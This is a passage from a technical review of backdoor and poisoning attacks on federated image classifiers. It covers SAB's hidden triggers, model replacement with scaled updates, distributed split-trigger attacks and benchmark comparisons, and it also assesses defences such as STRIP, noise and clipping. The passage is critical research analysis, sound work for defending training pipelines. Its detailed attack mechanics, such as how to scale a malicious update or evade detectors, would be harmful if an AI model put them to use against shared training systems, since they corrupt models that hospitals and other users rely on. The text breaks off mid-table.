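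The schedule also makes SAB's attacker stronger than those in the work SAB builds on. A tenth of all updates are malicious during the attack, and about 3 per cent are over the full 1,000 rounds. Zhang and colleagues let their attackers send between 0.2 and 1 per cent of the updates in their main experiments. In *Attack of the Tails* (2020), which uses unusual inputs as triggers, the attacker appears once every ten rounds. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) uses no schedule and draws malicious and honest clients together at random, with poison ratios from 1 to 10 per cent. That benchmark does not include SAB, so there is no result for SAB under a random draw.

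The server selects the clients for each round, so whoever controls it can include the same malicious client every time. Here, that is the outsourcing company. Xu and colleagues simulate a client but place it in every round, which only the company could guarantee in a network of this size. *Lotto* (2024) describes a way to stop a dishonest server from controlling the selection. Each client uses verifiable random numbers to work out whether it should take part, which keeps the share of compromised clients in a round close to their share of the population. If the company had one client among 3,000, that client would again be selected only about once in 300 rounds.

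The assumption that the attacker is in every round is easily met in a small group of hospitals. If there are only ten and all of them take part every time, a dishonest one doesn't need any influence over selection. But each participant would hold more data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, which is 5,000 for each of ten hospitals but only about 17 for each of 3,000 clients, if no two clients hold the same image. An honest update based on 5,000 images should be a steadier guide to the main task than one based on 17. It might also erase the backdoor faster or slower, but the experiment doesn't show which.

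### How much noise?

Xu and colleagues tested only one defence during training, adding random noise with a standard deviation (σ) of 0.001, which they call differential privacy. Their graphs show that SAB's success rate fell more gradually than those of the baselines, but they give no numbers for this. The noise also lowered main-task accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues used the same σ against Neurotoxin and described it as much smaller than the noise in work on private training. Sun and colleagues, who also wanted to stop backdoors rather than protect privacy, used a σ of 0.025 and clipped updates at length 5. Their backdoor survived the clipping alone, but adding the noise weakened it without hurting the main task much. Bagdasaryan and colleagues raised σ to 0.1 and still measured a backdoor accuracy of 25 per cent, and the settings that stopped their attack badly damaged the main task. The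 noise used against SAB and Neurotoxin was the smallest of these, although the values are not directly comparable because the models and the sizes of their updates differed.

As privacy protection, σ = 0.001 would be almost worthless. Suppose that the server clips each update at length 1 and averages ten of them. One client can then move the average by up to 0.1, which is 100 times σ. For Gaussian noise, the average privacy loss, the quantity that ε is meant to bound, is half the square of that ratio:

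½ × (0.1/0.001)² = 5,000

That is for one round in which the client takes part. McMahan and colleagues reached an ε of 4.6 for a whole training run. Xu and colleagues do not mention clipping, so there may be no limit on a client's influence, in which case no finite ε applies.

They also leave open whether the server adds the noise to the combined update or each client's software adds it before sending the update. A malicious client can leave out noise that its own software is supposed to add, but it can't stop the server from adding noise.

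### Whom does the hidden trigger deceive?

In federated learning, only the client sees its training images, as Xu and colleagues note. A dishonest hospital could put a bright yellow square on every poisoned photograph, and neither the company nor the other hospitals would see it. Xu and colleagues also argue that someone training a model could easily spot a visible patch and discard the image, but that danger applies to an attacker who contributes to a pooled dataset, as in the earlier experiments of Li and colleagues.

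Hiding the trigger during training helps in narrower cases, such as when a hospital's staff might notice an intruder's edits to its archive, or when a dishonest hospital's contract allows for an auditor. It matters more once the classifier is in use, because a doctor may look at the same photograph. Even then it may not matter much. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *STRIP* that many models run without anyone looking at the input, so a visible trigger may still go unnoticed.

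Xu and colleagues used three tests to measure how well SAB hides. With STRIP, the first, the model's user overlays an arriving image with clean ones and flags it if the model stays confident. The measure of confidence is the average entropy over N such blends:

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

Here yₙᵢ is the probability the model gives class i for blend n. H is 0 when one class gets all the probability and 1 when two classes split it evenly. The user first measures H for clean images and picks a threshold that would wrongly flag, say, 1 per cent of them. With that threshold on CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues detected all 2,000 marked images. In another test, ten blends were enough and added about 6 milliseconds to a classification that took under 5 milliseconds.

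For SAB, the entropies of marked and clean images overlapped, so no threshold would separate them. Xu and colleagues attribute SAB's stealth largely to a trigger that is faint and covers the whole image. But Gao and colleagues had already tested STRIP on a trigger that spread a cartoon picture over the entire image at 70 per cent transparency, and it detected every case. With a small trigger at 90 per cent transparency, it missed only 0.1 per cent. SAB more likely evades STRIP because its encoder makes a new residual for each image. Blending in another picture disturbs the match between the residual and its image, which makes the model's predictions less confident.

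Gao and colleagues designed STRIP for triggers that work on any input and warned that a trigger tied to certain classes may evade it. They thought such triggers would be harder to plant in federated learning, where other participants own the data for other classes. SAB's hidden string depends on the image's real class, so it is at least partly outside the range of triggers they designed STRIP to detect.

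Anyone who can query the model and has some clean images can run STRIP. A hospital could run it on every photograph it receives, without access to the model's parameters. The company could run it if photographs pass through its systems, but not during training, when it receives only updates.

The second test, Grad-CAM, produces a heat map of the areas that most influenced a prediction. It uses the gradients that reach the last convolutional layer, so running it requires the model itself, not just its answers. Each hospital in the training group has the model, but a clinic that sends photographs to an online service does not. In Xu and colleagues' examples, the heat maps for BadNets and DBA are concentrated on the trigger, while those for SAB are spread out. Grad-CAM also requires a marked image, which the other hospitals are unlikely to have before the attacker uses the backdoor.

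In the third test, Xu and colleagues compared the perceptual hash of each marked image with that of its original. Perceptual hashes are short fingerprints that are similar for images that look alike. The distances were close to zero on CIFAR-10 and larger on Fashion-MNIST, which they attributed to its plain black backgrounds. Small distances are expected because perceptual hashes are designed to ignore minor changes. The test makes little sense as a defence because it requires the original image, and someone who has the original can find any change by comparing the two files directly.

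### Access when the model is in use

After training, a SAB attacker must run the encoder on each photograph that the model is to misclassify. This is fast enough to be practical, since Li and colleagues needed only 0.2 seconds per image with a similar encoder. Getting access to the file between the camera and the classifier is harder. A member of the hospital's staff, someone who has broken into its imaging software, or a patient who uploads their own photograph might be able to do it.

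Xu and colleagues did not test SAB on physical objects, which they leave to future work with larger images. StegaStamp survives printing because its training included simulated distortions, and they do not describe any such training for SAB. SAB's trigger is also a residual computed for a particular picture, so it may not work in the next one. This matters for traffic signs, which they often use as an example, because a car's camera takes a new picture of a sign from a new angle every fraction of a second. A sticker on the sign works in all of these pictures.

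*Beyond Corner Patches* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) avoids the encoder by using triggers that could exist in the physical world. Its attack, SABLE, is unrelated to SAB despite the similar name. In one task, the model classifies hair colour, and the backdoor makes it output "black" when the person is wearing sunglasses. In the other, a small blue hat above a stop sign makes the model classify the sign as a different one. Once the model is in use, the attacker can only present inputs to it, for example by wearing sunglasses in front of a camera.

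The participation assumption is also more natural here, because all eight clients take part in every round and nobody has to control the selection. But two of the eight clients, or 25 per cent, are malicious, which is more than the 10 to 20 per cent that Herath and colleagues give as typical of their threat model.

The SABLE experiments compare two attackers that use the same trigger and differ only in their malicious training, a comparison that is missing for SAB. The simple attacker trains on a mixture of clean and marked images. The SABLE attacker also keeps its update close to the global model and trains the model to represent clean and marked versions of the same image differently. With plain averaging, these additions made little difference. On hair colour, the success rates were 91.7 per cent for SABLE and 91.6 per cent for the simple attack with one network, and 81.3 and 77.2 per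 cent with another.

The gap widened when the server used MultiKrum, an aggregation rule that discards updates far from the rest. With the second network, SABLE succeeded in 84.5 per cent of cases and the simple attack in 52.1 per cent. However, main-task accuracy was 79.5 per cent with SABLE, compared with 87.5 per cent when only honest clients took part. Xu and colleagues did not test SAB against any rule of this kind.

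SABLE has not been tested with physical objects either. Herath and colleagues added the sunglasses and hats with an image-editing model, discarded results with obvious flaws, and used edited images for both training and testing. They leave tests with real signs and sunglasses to later work.

Unlike hidden triggers, natural triggers can be set off by other people by accident. Anyone in sunglasses might activate the hair-colour backdoor, and with *STAIN-FL*, where one of the triggers is low light, nightfall is enough. Honest clients may also have photographs of people in sunglasses with the correct hair colour. Sun and colleagues allowed for this in their experiments and note that such examples can correct the backdoored model. Honest clients are very unlikely to have correctly labelled images that contain SAB's hidden string.

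## One compromised client: replacing the global model in a single round

The SAB experiments put an attacker in each of 300 rounds, but a single malicious update can be enough if the attacker makes it large. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed this in 2018, in the first full description of an attacker acting as a client. They call the method model replacement because the attacker tries to make the next global model equal to one the attacker has trained.

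Their attacker controls four things:

1. the training data of the compromised client
2. its training procedure, including the learning rate and the number of passes over the data
3. the parameters of the finished local model, which the attacker can change before sending its update
4. how it trains from one round to the next, so it can adapt to what happened earlier

The attacker controls the whole training process on one or a few clients, but not the aggregation rule or the honest clients' training. Malware on a phone could provide this control. Earlier work on poisoning usually assumed that the attacker controlled a significant share of all the training data. Controlling only the training data is not enough for model replacement.

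### How one update survives the averaging

The simplest attack is to train on a mixture of clean and trigger-carrying inputs and send the resulting update, but averaging removes most of the update's effect. With 100 clients and η = 1, the server multiplies every update by 1/100 before adding it to the global model. In model replacement, the attacker compensates by multiplying its update by 100 before sending it.

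Let X be the attacker's model, which starts as a copy of G(t) and learns both the main task and the backdoor. The attacker wants G(t+1) to equal X. If U is the update it sends, the aggregation rule becomes

X = G(t) + (η/n) [U + Σ (L_i − G(t))]

where the sum runs over the m − 1 honest clients in the round. Solving for U gives

U = (n/η)(X − G(t)) − Σ (L_i − G(t))

The attacker knows X and G(t) but cannot see the honest updates in the sum. Early in training, those updates have a lot in common, because every client is teaching the model the same basic patterns. Near convergence, they mostly reflect peculiarities of each client's data and roughly cancel. The attacker therefore leaves out the sum and sends

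U ≈ (n/η)(X − G(t))

The factor n/η is the scaling factor. Putting this update back into the aggregation rule shows what the server obtains:

G(t+1) = X + (η/n) Σ (L_i − G(t))

The new global model is the attacker's model plus whatever the honest clients contributed in that round.

Suppose 10 of 100 clients take part in each round, and one parameter is 2.0 in G(t) and 2.5 in X. The table gives the result for two values of η.

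| | η = 1 | η = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling factor, n/η | 100 | 10 |
| Attacker's scaled update | +50 | +5 |
| New value if the honest updates sum to +0.2 | 2.502 | 2.52 |
| New value if the honest updates sum to +9 | 2.59 | 3.4 |
| New value if the attacker sends +0.5 unscaled and the honest updates sum to +0.2 | 2.007 | 2.07 |

With η = 10, the server takes a plain average of the ten local models, and the scaling factor equals the number of clients in the round. The attacker can send a much smaller update, but the honest clients also have ten times as much influence on the result. If their updates all point the same way, as they might early in training, the new value ends up far from 2.5.

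With the three hospitals in the earlier example, the factor is only 3. An attacker trying to move the global value from 2.0 to 3.1 would send 3 × 1.1 = +3.3 and get 3.17. In that example, the attacker reached exactly 3.1 by sending +3.1, which accounted for the other hospitals' updates totaling +0.2.

For a server that weights clients by the amount of data they hold, Sun and colleagues give the factor as the total number of training examples held by all clients in the round, divided by η times the attacker's own number. In their version of the rule, η = 1 gives the full weighted average, so a hospital with half of all the photographs would need a factor of 2. A hospital that overstated the size of its dataset could use a smaller factor.

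### What the attacker has to know

To calculate the factor exactly, the attacker needs n and η. A hospital probably knows how many others are in its group, but someone who has compromised a phone may know neither number. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest that the attacker instead estimate the factor by raising it each round and checking how well the backdoor works in the next global model. A hospital that takes part in every round can do this, but a phone that the server selects only once cannot.

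The attack can still work if the attacker guesses the factor poorly. In a word-prediction experiment where the correct factor was 100, smaller factors still gave high backdoor accuracy, and much larger ones did not ruin the model's performance on the main task.

Timing matters more. The researchers trained a word-prediction model for 10,000 rounds and tried the attack at different points. Backdoors planted in the earliest rounds soon disappeared because the honest clients' combined updates were still large and overwrote them, while those planted after round 1,000 tended to last. A client cannot choose when the server selects it, but if the system keeps training after deployment, the attacker may be selected once the model has converged.

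If the hospitals stop training and install one finished version, the best round to attack is the last, because no honest update follows it. The attacker then has to know which round is the last, or attack more than once.

### The 2018 experiments

For image classification, Bagdasaryan and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among 100 clients and selected 10 for each round. They planted a semantic backdoor that made the model label a car as a bird if it was green, had racing stripes, or was in front of a vertically striped wall. Only the attacker had training images with the chosen feature.

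CIFAR-10 contains 30 suitable photographs of green cars, 21 of racing stripes and 12 of striped walls, and the researchers held back three of each kind for testing. For each kind, they measured backdoor accuracy, their term for the attack success rate, on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of the three test photographs. A result near 100 per cent is therefore weak evidence of how the model would treat other green cars.

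The word-prediction experiment used posts by 83,293 Reddit users. Each user was a client, and the server selected 100 per round. The attacker wanted the model to finish a particular sentence with a chosen word, for example "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is". The scaling factor was 100 in both experiments.

In the single-round tests, the attacker sent one update after five ordinary rounds, and only honest clients trained the model for the next 95 rounds. Backdoor accuracy rose immediately to almost 100 per cent and then gradually declined, while main-task accuracy did not fall. An attacker who poisoned its data without scaling the update failed to plant the backdoor.

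How long the backdoor lasted depended on the trigger. The striped wall worked better than green cars, possibly because green cars looked more like the honest clients' images. In word prediction, backdoors with common trigger sentences faded faster, but even a poor one lasted more than 20 rounds. About 94 per cent of that model's parameters represent individual words, and a client changes only those for words in its own data. If few people use the trigger words, honest updates rarely change the parameters that hold the backdoor.

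The CIFAR-10 set-up probably also helped the backdoor persist. With η = 1 and 10 of 100 clients in each round, the global model moves only a tenth of the way towards the average of the local models, so honest clients overwrite the backdoor slowly. *BackFed* tested a server that moved the model by the same fraction and found that backdoors lasted longer than with larger steps. Small steps do not explain the Reddit results, because η was 800 there and the model moved 96 per cent of the way.

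The researchers also tested attackers with several clients, who get more chances to take part. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with 1 per cent of the clients achieved the same backdoor accuracy as a data-poisoning attacker with 20 per cent. On Reddit, 8 compromised clients were enough for a mean backdoor accuracy of 50 per cent over 100 rounds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues say in their introduction that data poisoning needed 400 clients for this, but their results give 2.5 per cent, which is about 2,080. Data poisoning therefore needed either 50 or 260 times as many clients as model replacement.

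The figure of 8 also looks slightly optimistic. If the server selects clients at random, it will pick one of the 8 from the 83,293 about once in 100 rounds on average, with a 38 per cent chance of never picking any of them in that time. Even a backdoor that worked perfectly from the first malicious update onwards would then average only about 36 per cent over those rounds. The difference from the reported result could be due to a lucky draw or to rounding, since the attacker's share is given as 0.01 per cent of clients.

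Model replacement also worked with a pixel pattern, a trigger that the attacker must add to each image, as in SAB. But the attacker needed 20,000 clean training images, compared with 640 for the car backdoors. With fewer, the attacker's model overfitted and labelled most images as birds. Those 20,000 images are two fifths of the CIFAR-10 training set, far more than one of 100 clients would normally hold. Sun and colleagues also warn that an attacker may struggle to get enough data resembling the honest clients'. A single hospital could perhaps make up the shortfall with public photographs.

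All these results date from 2018, and in the main experiments the server averaged whatever updates it received. In 2025, *BackFed* tested scaled updates on CIFAR-10 with a patch as the trigger. The attack success rate was 99.4 per cent with plain averaging, 0.8 per cent when the server discarded extreme values of each parameter before averaging, and zero when it clipped the length of each update. A tenth of all clients attacked in the same round, so the attacker was stronger than a single compromised client.

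### Would the server notice?

Scaling an update multiplies its length by the scaling factor, which makes the update conspicuous. In the handwritten-digit experiments of Sun and colleagues, about 90 per cent of honest updates had a length below 2 in most rounds. With 30 equally weighted clients per round and a full average, an attacker whose model differed from the global model by a length of 1 would have to send an update of length 30 to replace it.

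The length of the update also depends on the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues compared several sentences at a scaling factor of 80. Teaching the model to write "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria tastes" took an update of length 26.7. When the trigger ended in the much more common word "is" and the target was the rarer word "palatable", the length was 89.5. An attacker free to choose the backdoor would combine an unusual trigger with a common output.

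They nevertheless thought that a server would struggle to detect the attack. Honest clients have very different data, so their updates can look unusual too, and a server that rejects them loses some of the variety that federated learning is meant to capture. In one test, they trained an image classifier for 100 more rounds after it had reached 91 per cent accuracy. In those rounds, 28 of the 100 clients sent at least one local model that was only 10 per cent accurate, which is no better than guessing. Secure aggregation would prevent the server from inspecting individual updates. An attacker can also train its update to look ordinary, by adding a penalty to its training loss based on whatever the server's detector measures.

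Variation in clients' data explains why low accuracy is a poor warning sign better than it explains why a very long update would also be a poor one. A client with unusual photographs may well send an inaccurate model, but it has no obvious reason to send an update 100 times as long as everyone else's.

Researchers still disagree about how realistic model replacement is. *CARVY-FL* (2026) makes a backdoor combined with model replacement its main threat, because the attack leaves ordinary performance almost intact and is hard to detect. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls the method highly effective but less realistic in practice, and considers malicious updates spread over several rounds a realistic scenario. The number of clients in the round probably matters a great deal. If the server takes a plain average, the attacker must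 multiply its update by that number. With three hospitals the factor is 3, which might pass for natural variation, while with 5,000 phones it is 5,000.

### One malicious update or many

An attack is single-shot if all its malicious updates arrive in one round, and multi-shot if the attacker sends them over a longer period. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) calls a backdoor's success before the last malicious update "exposure" rather than "persistence", because the attacker is still renewing the backdoor. The 100-round averages for attackers with several Reddit clients therefore mix exposure with persistence, while the single-round tests measure persistence directly.

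Repeating the attack can partly make up for controlling only one client. When Lian and colleagues used scaled updates, one attacker who injected the backdoor four times came within 6.1 percentage points of four attackers' success rate.

SAB is a multi-shot attack. The attacker trims its update instead of enlarging it, and relies on taking part in every round to build up the backdoor. The attacker needs neither n nor η. Xu and colleagues would allow the attacker to scale the update, since a client may change its values drastically, but their method does not include scaling.

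The two attacks also differ in learning rate. The model-replacement attacker started below the honest clients' rate, at half of it on CIFAR-10 and a tenth on Reddit. This kept X close to the current global model and was meant to help the backdoor last. Xu and colleagues give the SAB attacker's rate as 20 times the honest clients' rate before the attack. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that raising the learning rate causes the global model to lose the backdoor, so the attacker has to take part in every round. SAB's results do not fit this argument well, since its success rate on CIFAR-10 was still 90 per cent at least 600 rounds after the attack stopped.

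### One agency in a surveillance system

*STAIN-FL*, from August 2026, tests an attack in a small group, where a malicious client needs little scaling. Four agencies train a shared model to distinguish normal surveillance videos from those showing incidents such as assaults or robberies. One agency is compromised, and the server is honest.

The attacker can change its own labels, training settings and update. It knows the model's structure and how training works, but cannot access the other agencies' videos or control the aggregation rule. All four agencies take part in every round.

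The compromised agency relabels its dark videos of incidents as normal, so that the model will miss incidents in poor light. After training, it keeps only its changes to the 5 to 25 per cent of parameters that have been changing least, and multiplies those changes by 1.5. This combines the idea behind Neurotoxin with mild scaling.

The experiments used 1,900 videos, and a pretrained network reduced each one to 1,024 numbers before training. The compromised agency held 582 of the clients' 1,520 videos, more than any other agency. If the server weights updates by the amount of data, the compromised agency would have to multiply its update by about 2.6 for full replacement. Multiplying it by 1.5 moves the chosen parameters 57 per cent of the way to the attacker's values, before the other agencies' updates are added.

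The attack began in round 50 of 1,000. The agency sent malicious updates intermittently in the sparse version and throughout the attack in the continuous version. The server used either FedAvg or FedProx, a variant in which each client's training penalises large departures from the global model. The table gives averages over five choices of how many parameters to keep, with five runs for each.

| Attack | Method | Drop in main-task accuracy | Peak attack success rate | Rounds until the rate settled below 25% |
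|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | FedAvg | 1.66% | 56.7% | 120 |
| Continuous | FedAvg | 7.51% | 77.1% | 82 |
| Sparse | FedProx | 1.03% | 54.2% | 119 |
| Continuous | FedProx | 4.23% | 72.6% | 136 |

At its peak, the sparse attack made the model miss more than half of the dark incidents, with little loss of main-task accuracy. Accuracy normally varied by 2 to 3 per cent between rounds, so the agencies would probably not notice a drop of 1.66 per cent. The continuous attack worked better but was easier to spot.

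FedProx appears to limit the damage, but its penalty runs in the client's own software. *STAIN-FL* assumes the attacker can change its own local training, so a real attacker could switch the penalty off.

The evidence for persistence is weaker than the figure of 336 rounds above 25 per cent suggests. That figure is a cumulative count, and the table shows that the success rate settled below 25 per cent after 120 rounds on average. Both numbers can be right only if the rate sometimes rose above 25 per cent again after settling, so the 120-round figure presumably ignores brief fluctuations. With the 50 per cent threshold that Zhang and colleagues use, the sparse backdoor under FedAvg was effective for only two or three rounds after the attack.

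The success rate also includes mistakes that a clean model would make. If a clean model misses a fifth of the dark incidents, a success rate that stays near 20 per cent for hundreds of rounds is not evidence that the backdoor survived. Only the dark videos among the 190 incident videos in the test set counted towards the rate, so a few videos could change it noticeably.

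## Several compromised clients: distributed backdoors and the attacker's budget

An attacker who controls several clients can split a backdoor among them. Two compromised clients in the same round can replace the global model by each scaling up their update half as much as a single client would need to. Clipping is also less effective against several clients, because a server that limits each update to length S still allows four compromised clients a combined contribution of up to 4S.

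*Power to the Clients* (2025) calls it collusion when clients coordinate to strengthen an attack or to get past defences designed for independent attackers. One example is the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), in which each compromised client trains on only one piece of the trigger.

### A trigger in four pieces

*DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) uses a trigger made of four short white bars near the top left corner of an image. On CIFAR-10 each bar is 1 pixel high and 6 pixels wide, for a total of 24 pixels. The attacker controls four of the 100 clients and gives each one a different bar. Each client adds its bar to some of its training images, labels them as birds, and trains on them together with correctly labelled images. No client trains on the whole trigger, but the attacker puts all four bars on the images it wants the finished model to misclassify.

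The four clients control their own data and training settings, but they cannot change the aggregation rule or anyone else's update. They have to agree in advance on the trigger, the chosen class and which bar each will use. After that they don't need to communicate.

Xie and colleagues compared DBA with a single client that trained on all four bars, keeping the total number of trigger pixels about equal. DBA did better on three image datasets and one dataset of loan records. In one test on handwritten digits, each attacker sent a single scaled update. Fifty rounds later, the attack success rate was 89 per cent for DBA and 21 per cent for the single attacker. The researchers concluded that splitting the trigger made the backdoor more effective, more persistent and harder to detect.

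However, DBA also had four attackers, while the other attack had one. In the repeated-attack experiments, the researchers put every attacker into every round, so four of the ten updates were malicious under DBA and only one under the other attack. If the server had picked ten of the 100 clients at random, all four attackers would have appeared together about once in 18,700 rounds. With random selection, an attacker would need to compromise 40 clients to average four per round. If ten hospitals all took part in every round, the attacker would still need to compromise four of them.

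The evidence on detection has the same weakness. FoolsGold, an aggregation rule, gives less weight to clients whose updates keep resembling each other. On the digits, DBA's success rate against it was 91.6 per cent by round 30, compared with 2.9 per cent for the single attacker. But FoolsGold gave each of the four DBA clients almost the same weight as the single attacker, so together they had about four times as much influence on the global model.

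Xie and colleagues ran a closer comparison, in which the single attacker injected its backdoor as many times as the DBA clients did. When they also reduced the share of marked examples in each of the single attacker's batches, DBA did better on the loan records and the digits, while the single attacker did better on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. When they instead gave the single attacker less training data for each update, DBA's backdoor still lasted longer. They considered the first comparison not entirely fair, because one client could attack several times.

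### Separating the attackers from the pieces

Lian and colleagues reviewed nineteen studies of distributed and coordinated backdoors in November 2026 and found none that compared a split trigger with the whole trigger in the hands of the same attackers. They then made that comparison themselves in 875 training runs. The main experiments had four arms:

- in arm A, one client attacks with the whole trigger
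- in arm B, four clients attack, each with the whole trigger
- in arm C, four clients attack, each with one piece, as in DBA
- in arm D, four clients attack, each with two pieces, so that every piece is shared by two clients

The arms share the same clients, data and sequence of randomly selected participants. The difference between B and A is therefore the effect of adding attackers, and the difference between C and B is the effect of splitting the trigger. DBA's original experiments compared C with A, which combines the two effects.

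In the main setting, the server picks 10 of 100 clients at random in each round and averages their updates. For 200 rounds, the compromised clients attack whenever the server selects them, without scaling their updates. They then leave, and honest clients train for 100 more rounds. The table gives average success rates over five repetitions on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network.

| Arm | Attackers | Trigger used by each | End of attack | After 100 honest rounds |
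|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Whole | 51.5% | 17.2% |
| B | 4 | Whole | 87.0% | 53.2% |
| C | 4 | One piece | 86.4% | 43.6% |
| D | 4 | Two pieces | 88.4% | 56.6% |

Arm B shows that the extra attackers account for all of the 35-point gain from A to C at the end of the attack, which the original comparison of those two arms would attribute to DBA. Splitting the trigger made almost no difference at first, but the split backdoor then faded faster. When each client had two pieces, the backdoor lasted about as well as with the whole trigger.

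Adding attackers raised the success rate in every repetition of every setting measured, with average gains ranging from 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points. The smallest gain was on a simple digit classifier, where one attacker already succeeded about 92 per cent of the time. The largest came from comparing one attacker with fourteen. With four attackers, the largest gain was 64.6 points.

Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the success rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points in settings where the split and whole-trigger attacks had the same opportunity for tuning. On two small networks, the split attack at first trailed by up to 56.1 points because the researchers had chosen the amount of local training to suit the whole-trigger attack. When the attackers made six passes over their data instead of two, the split attack did slightly better than the whole-trigger attack.

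Lian and colleagues also repeated the scaled version of DBA, in which the attackers inject their updates one after another. After 100 honest rounds, four attackers with pieces of the trigger were 8.5 points ahead of a single attacker who had injected once, which agrees with the original finding. But four attackers who each used the whole trigger were 22.8 points ahead of that single attacker. One client that injected the whole trigger four times also beat the four clients with pieces, by about 7 points. An attacker may therefore need only one compromised client if it is selected often enough.

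### Pieces that work alone

Xie and colleagues treated the pieces as parts of one trigger that the global model assembles. In one example, a digit with any single bar was still classified correctly, and only the four bars together changed the classification. Lian and colleagues tested every combination of bars and found that most of the backdoor's effect did not require all four.

In the arm C models, the best single piece of the trigger had a median success rate 86 per cent as high as the full trigger's. In 19 of 60 such models, one piece alone worked at least 80 per cent of the time. When the attackers had trained on the whole trigger, the best piece was only 19 per cent as effective as the full trigger. No model in any arm needed all the pieces.

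An attacker can therefore often activate a split backdoor with a quarter of the trigger. Defenders who test a repaired model only with the full trigger could also miss a piece that still works. When Lian and colleagues repaired models with Neural Cleanse, it suppressed the pieces along with the full trigger. But they also checked fifteen papers that use DBA to evaluate attacks or defences, and none had tested single pieces.

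The position of the pieces matters too. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, after 100 honest rounds, the split trigger was 9.6 points behind the whole one in DBA's compact layout. It was 3.8 points ahead with the bars 8 pixels apart, and 16.6 points ahead with one bar in each corner of the image. The split trigger also beat the whole one in the corner layout with another network, on a greyscale version of CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs.

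Xie and colleagues had found the opposite. Their attack did badly with the bars in the corners, and they suggested that a convolutional network, which processes small areas, might be unable to connect pieces so far apart. If each bar works as its own trigger, the network does not have to connect them. The two experiments also differed in method. The earlier one sent scaled updates once, while the later one sent ordinary updates over 200 rounds. The corner layout also failed on small networks in the later experiments, at least with two passes of local training. It is still unclear whether the split trigger benefits from the distance between the bars or from their position at the edge of the image.

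Splitting the trigger did not help malicious updates evade the server's defences. Under three defences that filter or reweight updates, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 9.4 to 27.7 per cent with the whole trigger and 3.0 to 8.8 per cent with the split one.

### Attacks under common assumptions

Lian and colleagues varied one attack, while *BackFed*, from July 2025, applies the same attacker assumptions to many attacks. The attacker controls 10 per cent of the clients, and the server selects participants at random. The attacker can share updates and triggers among the compromised clients, but knows nothing about the honest clients or the aggregation rule. The compromised clients attack for 300 rounds after the global model has converged, and honest clients then train for another 300.

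The table shows the results with plain averaging. FEMNIST is a collection of handwritten characters sorted by writer. The success rate is an average over the last 30 rounds of the attack. Persistence is the number of later rounds in which the success rate stayed above 50 per cent.

| Attack | Trigger | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 persistence | FEMNIST success | FEMNIST persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
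| Fixed pattern | The same patch for every client | 58.2% | 263 | 65.2% | 48 |
| DBA | A patch split among clients | 37.8% | 0 | 0.2% | 0 |
| Edge-case | Naturally unusual inputs | 46.6% | 0 | 91.6% | 198 |
| A3FL | A patch optimised during the attack | 96.9% | 299 | 60.1% | 40 |
| IBA | Changes from a trained generator | 100.0% | 299 | 97.6% | 299 |

DBA suffered most, falling 20 points behind the fixed patch on CIFAR-10 and 65 points behind on FEMNIST, where it failed completely. *BackFed* attributes this to random selection, because the pieces of the trigger no longer arrive together, and reports that DBA improved when its attackers took part at the same time.

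Experiments by Lian and colleagues suggest that timing is only part of the explanation. They repeated their comparison with all four compromised clients participating in every round. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, splitting made almost no difference at the end of the attack, whether or not participation was forced. With a small network on handwritten digits, the split attack was more than 50 points behind in both cases. Forced participation reduced the gap substantially only on Fashion-MNIST, from 54 points to 21. *BackFed* also used a small network on FEMNIST, so DBA's clients may not have trained long enough there.

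A3FL's success rate was 37 points lower on FEMNIST than on CIFAR-10, probably because small greyscale images leave less room to optimise a trigger. *BackFed* also corrected an error in A3FL's published code that had allowed impossible pixel values, after which the attack's success rate fell significantly.

Neurotoxin, which inspired SAB's bottom-95% rule, did worse when the compromised clients held different training data. Earlier experiments had often given them all the same data. With different data, each client avoids a different set of parameters, so together they change more of the parameters that honest clients also use. SAB could have the same problem, because under equation 8 each attacker ranks the values of its own gradient, and clients with different photographs would probably drop different values.

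IBA is the closest of these attacks to SAB, because both use a neural network to produce the trigger. IBA trains its network against the current global model to find image changes that already push images towards the chosen class. Its trigger worked on up to 60 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images before any client had sent a malicious update. SAB's encoder learns only to hide a string, without access to the model, so IBA's results are not a good guide to SAB's. IBA's clients also have to exchange the trained generator during the attack, whereas SAB's could share one encoder in advance.

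### How realistic is collusion?

Instead of splitting a trigger, colluding clients can all use the same one and coordinate their updates. Lian and colleagues describe an attack in which the clients alter their updates so that each is shorter but the sum stays the same. A server that inspects updates one at a time would be less likely to notice the attack. In *ADCA* (2026), the colluding clients learn how best to combine their local models without knowing the aggregation rule or the honest clients' updates. Unlike DBA, this requires the colluding clients to communicate during training.

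*XFED* (2026) argues that collusion is impractical because a successful attack usually requires about 20 per cent of all clients, and that it is not a realistic threat among a few organisations. It proposes attackers who work independently instead. But *XFED* covers attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy, and backdoors seem to need fewer clients. Lian and colleagues planted theirs using 4 per cent of clients. Even 20 per cent of a ten-hospital group is only two hospitals. Two hospitals are unlikely to conspire, but an intruder who broke into both could use them without their agreement.

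When the clients are phones, an attacker might create fake ones instead of compromising real ones. *XFED* mentions earlier attacks that run many fake clients cheaply on emulators or virtual machines. Verifying participants would make this harder.

### SAB's budget

A percentage of compromised clients says little about how much an attacker did. Lian and colleagues define the attacker's budget by five quantities:

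1. the number of clients the attacker controls
2. the number of malicious updates they submit
3. the number of marked training images behind those updates
4. the total weight of those updates in the aggregation
5. the total number of trigger pixels in the marked images

Two attacks cannot always match on all five. On CIFAR-10, each malicious client marked 5 of the 64 images in a batch, which comes to 120 trigger pixels per batch with the whole 24-pixel trigger but only 30 with one bar. Equalising the pixels meant putting the whole trigger on about a quarter as many images. In that comparison, the split trigger was 5.8 points ahead at the end of the attack and 1.5 points behind after 100 honest rounds.

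The description of the SAB experiments gives only part of this budget. The table fills it in for CIFAR-10.

| Quantity | What Xu and colleagues report or imply | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
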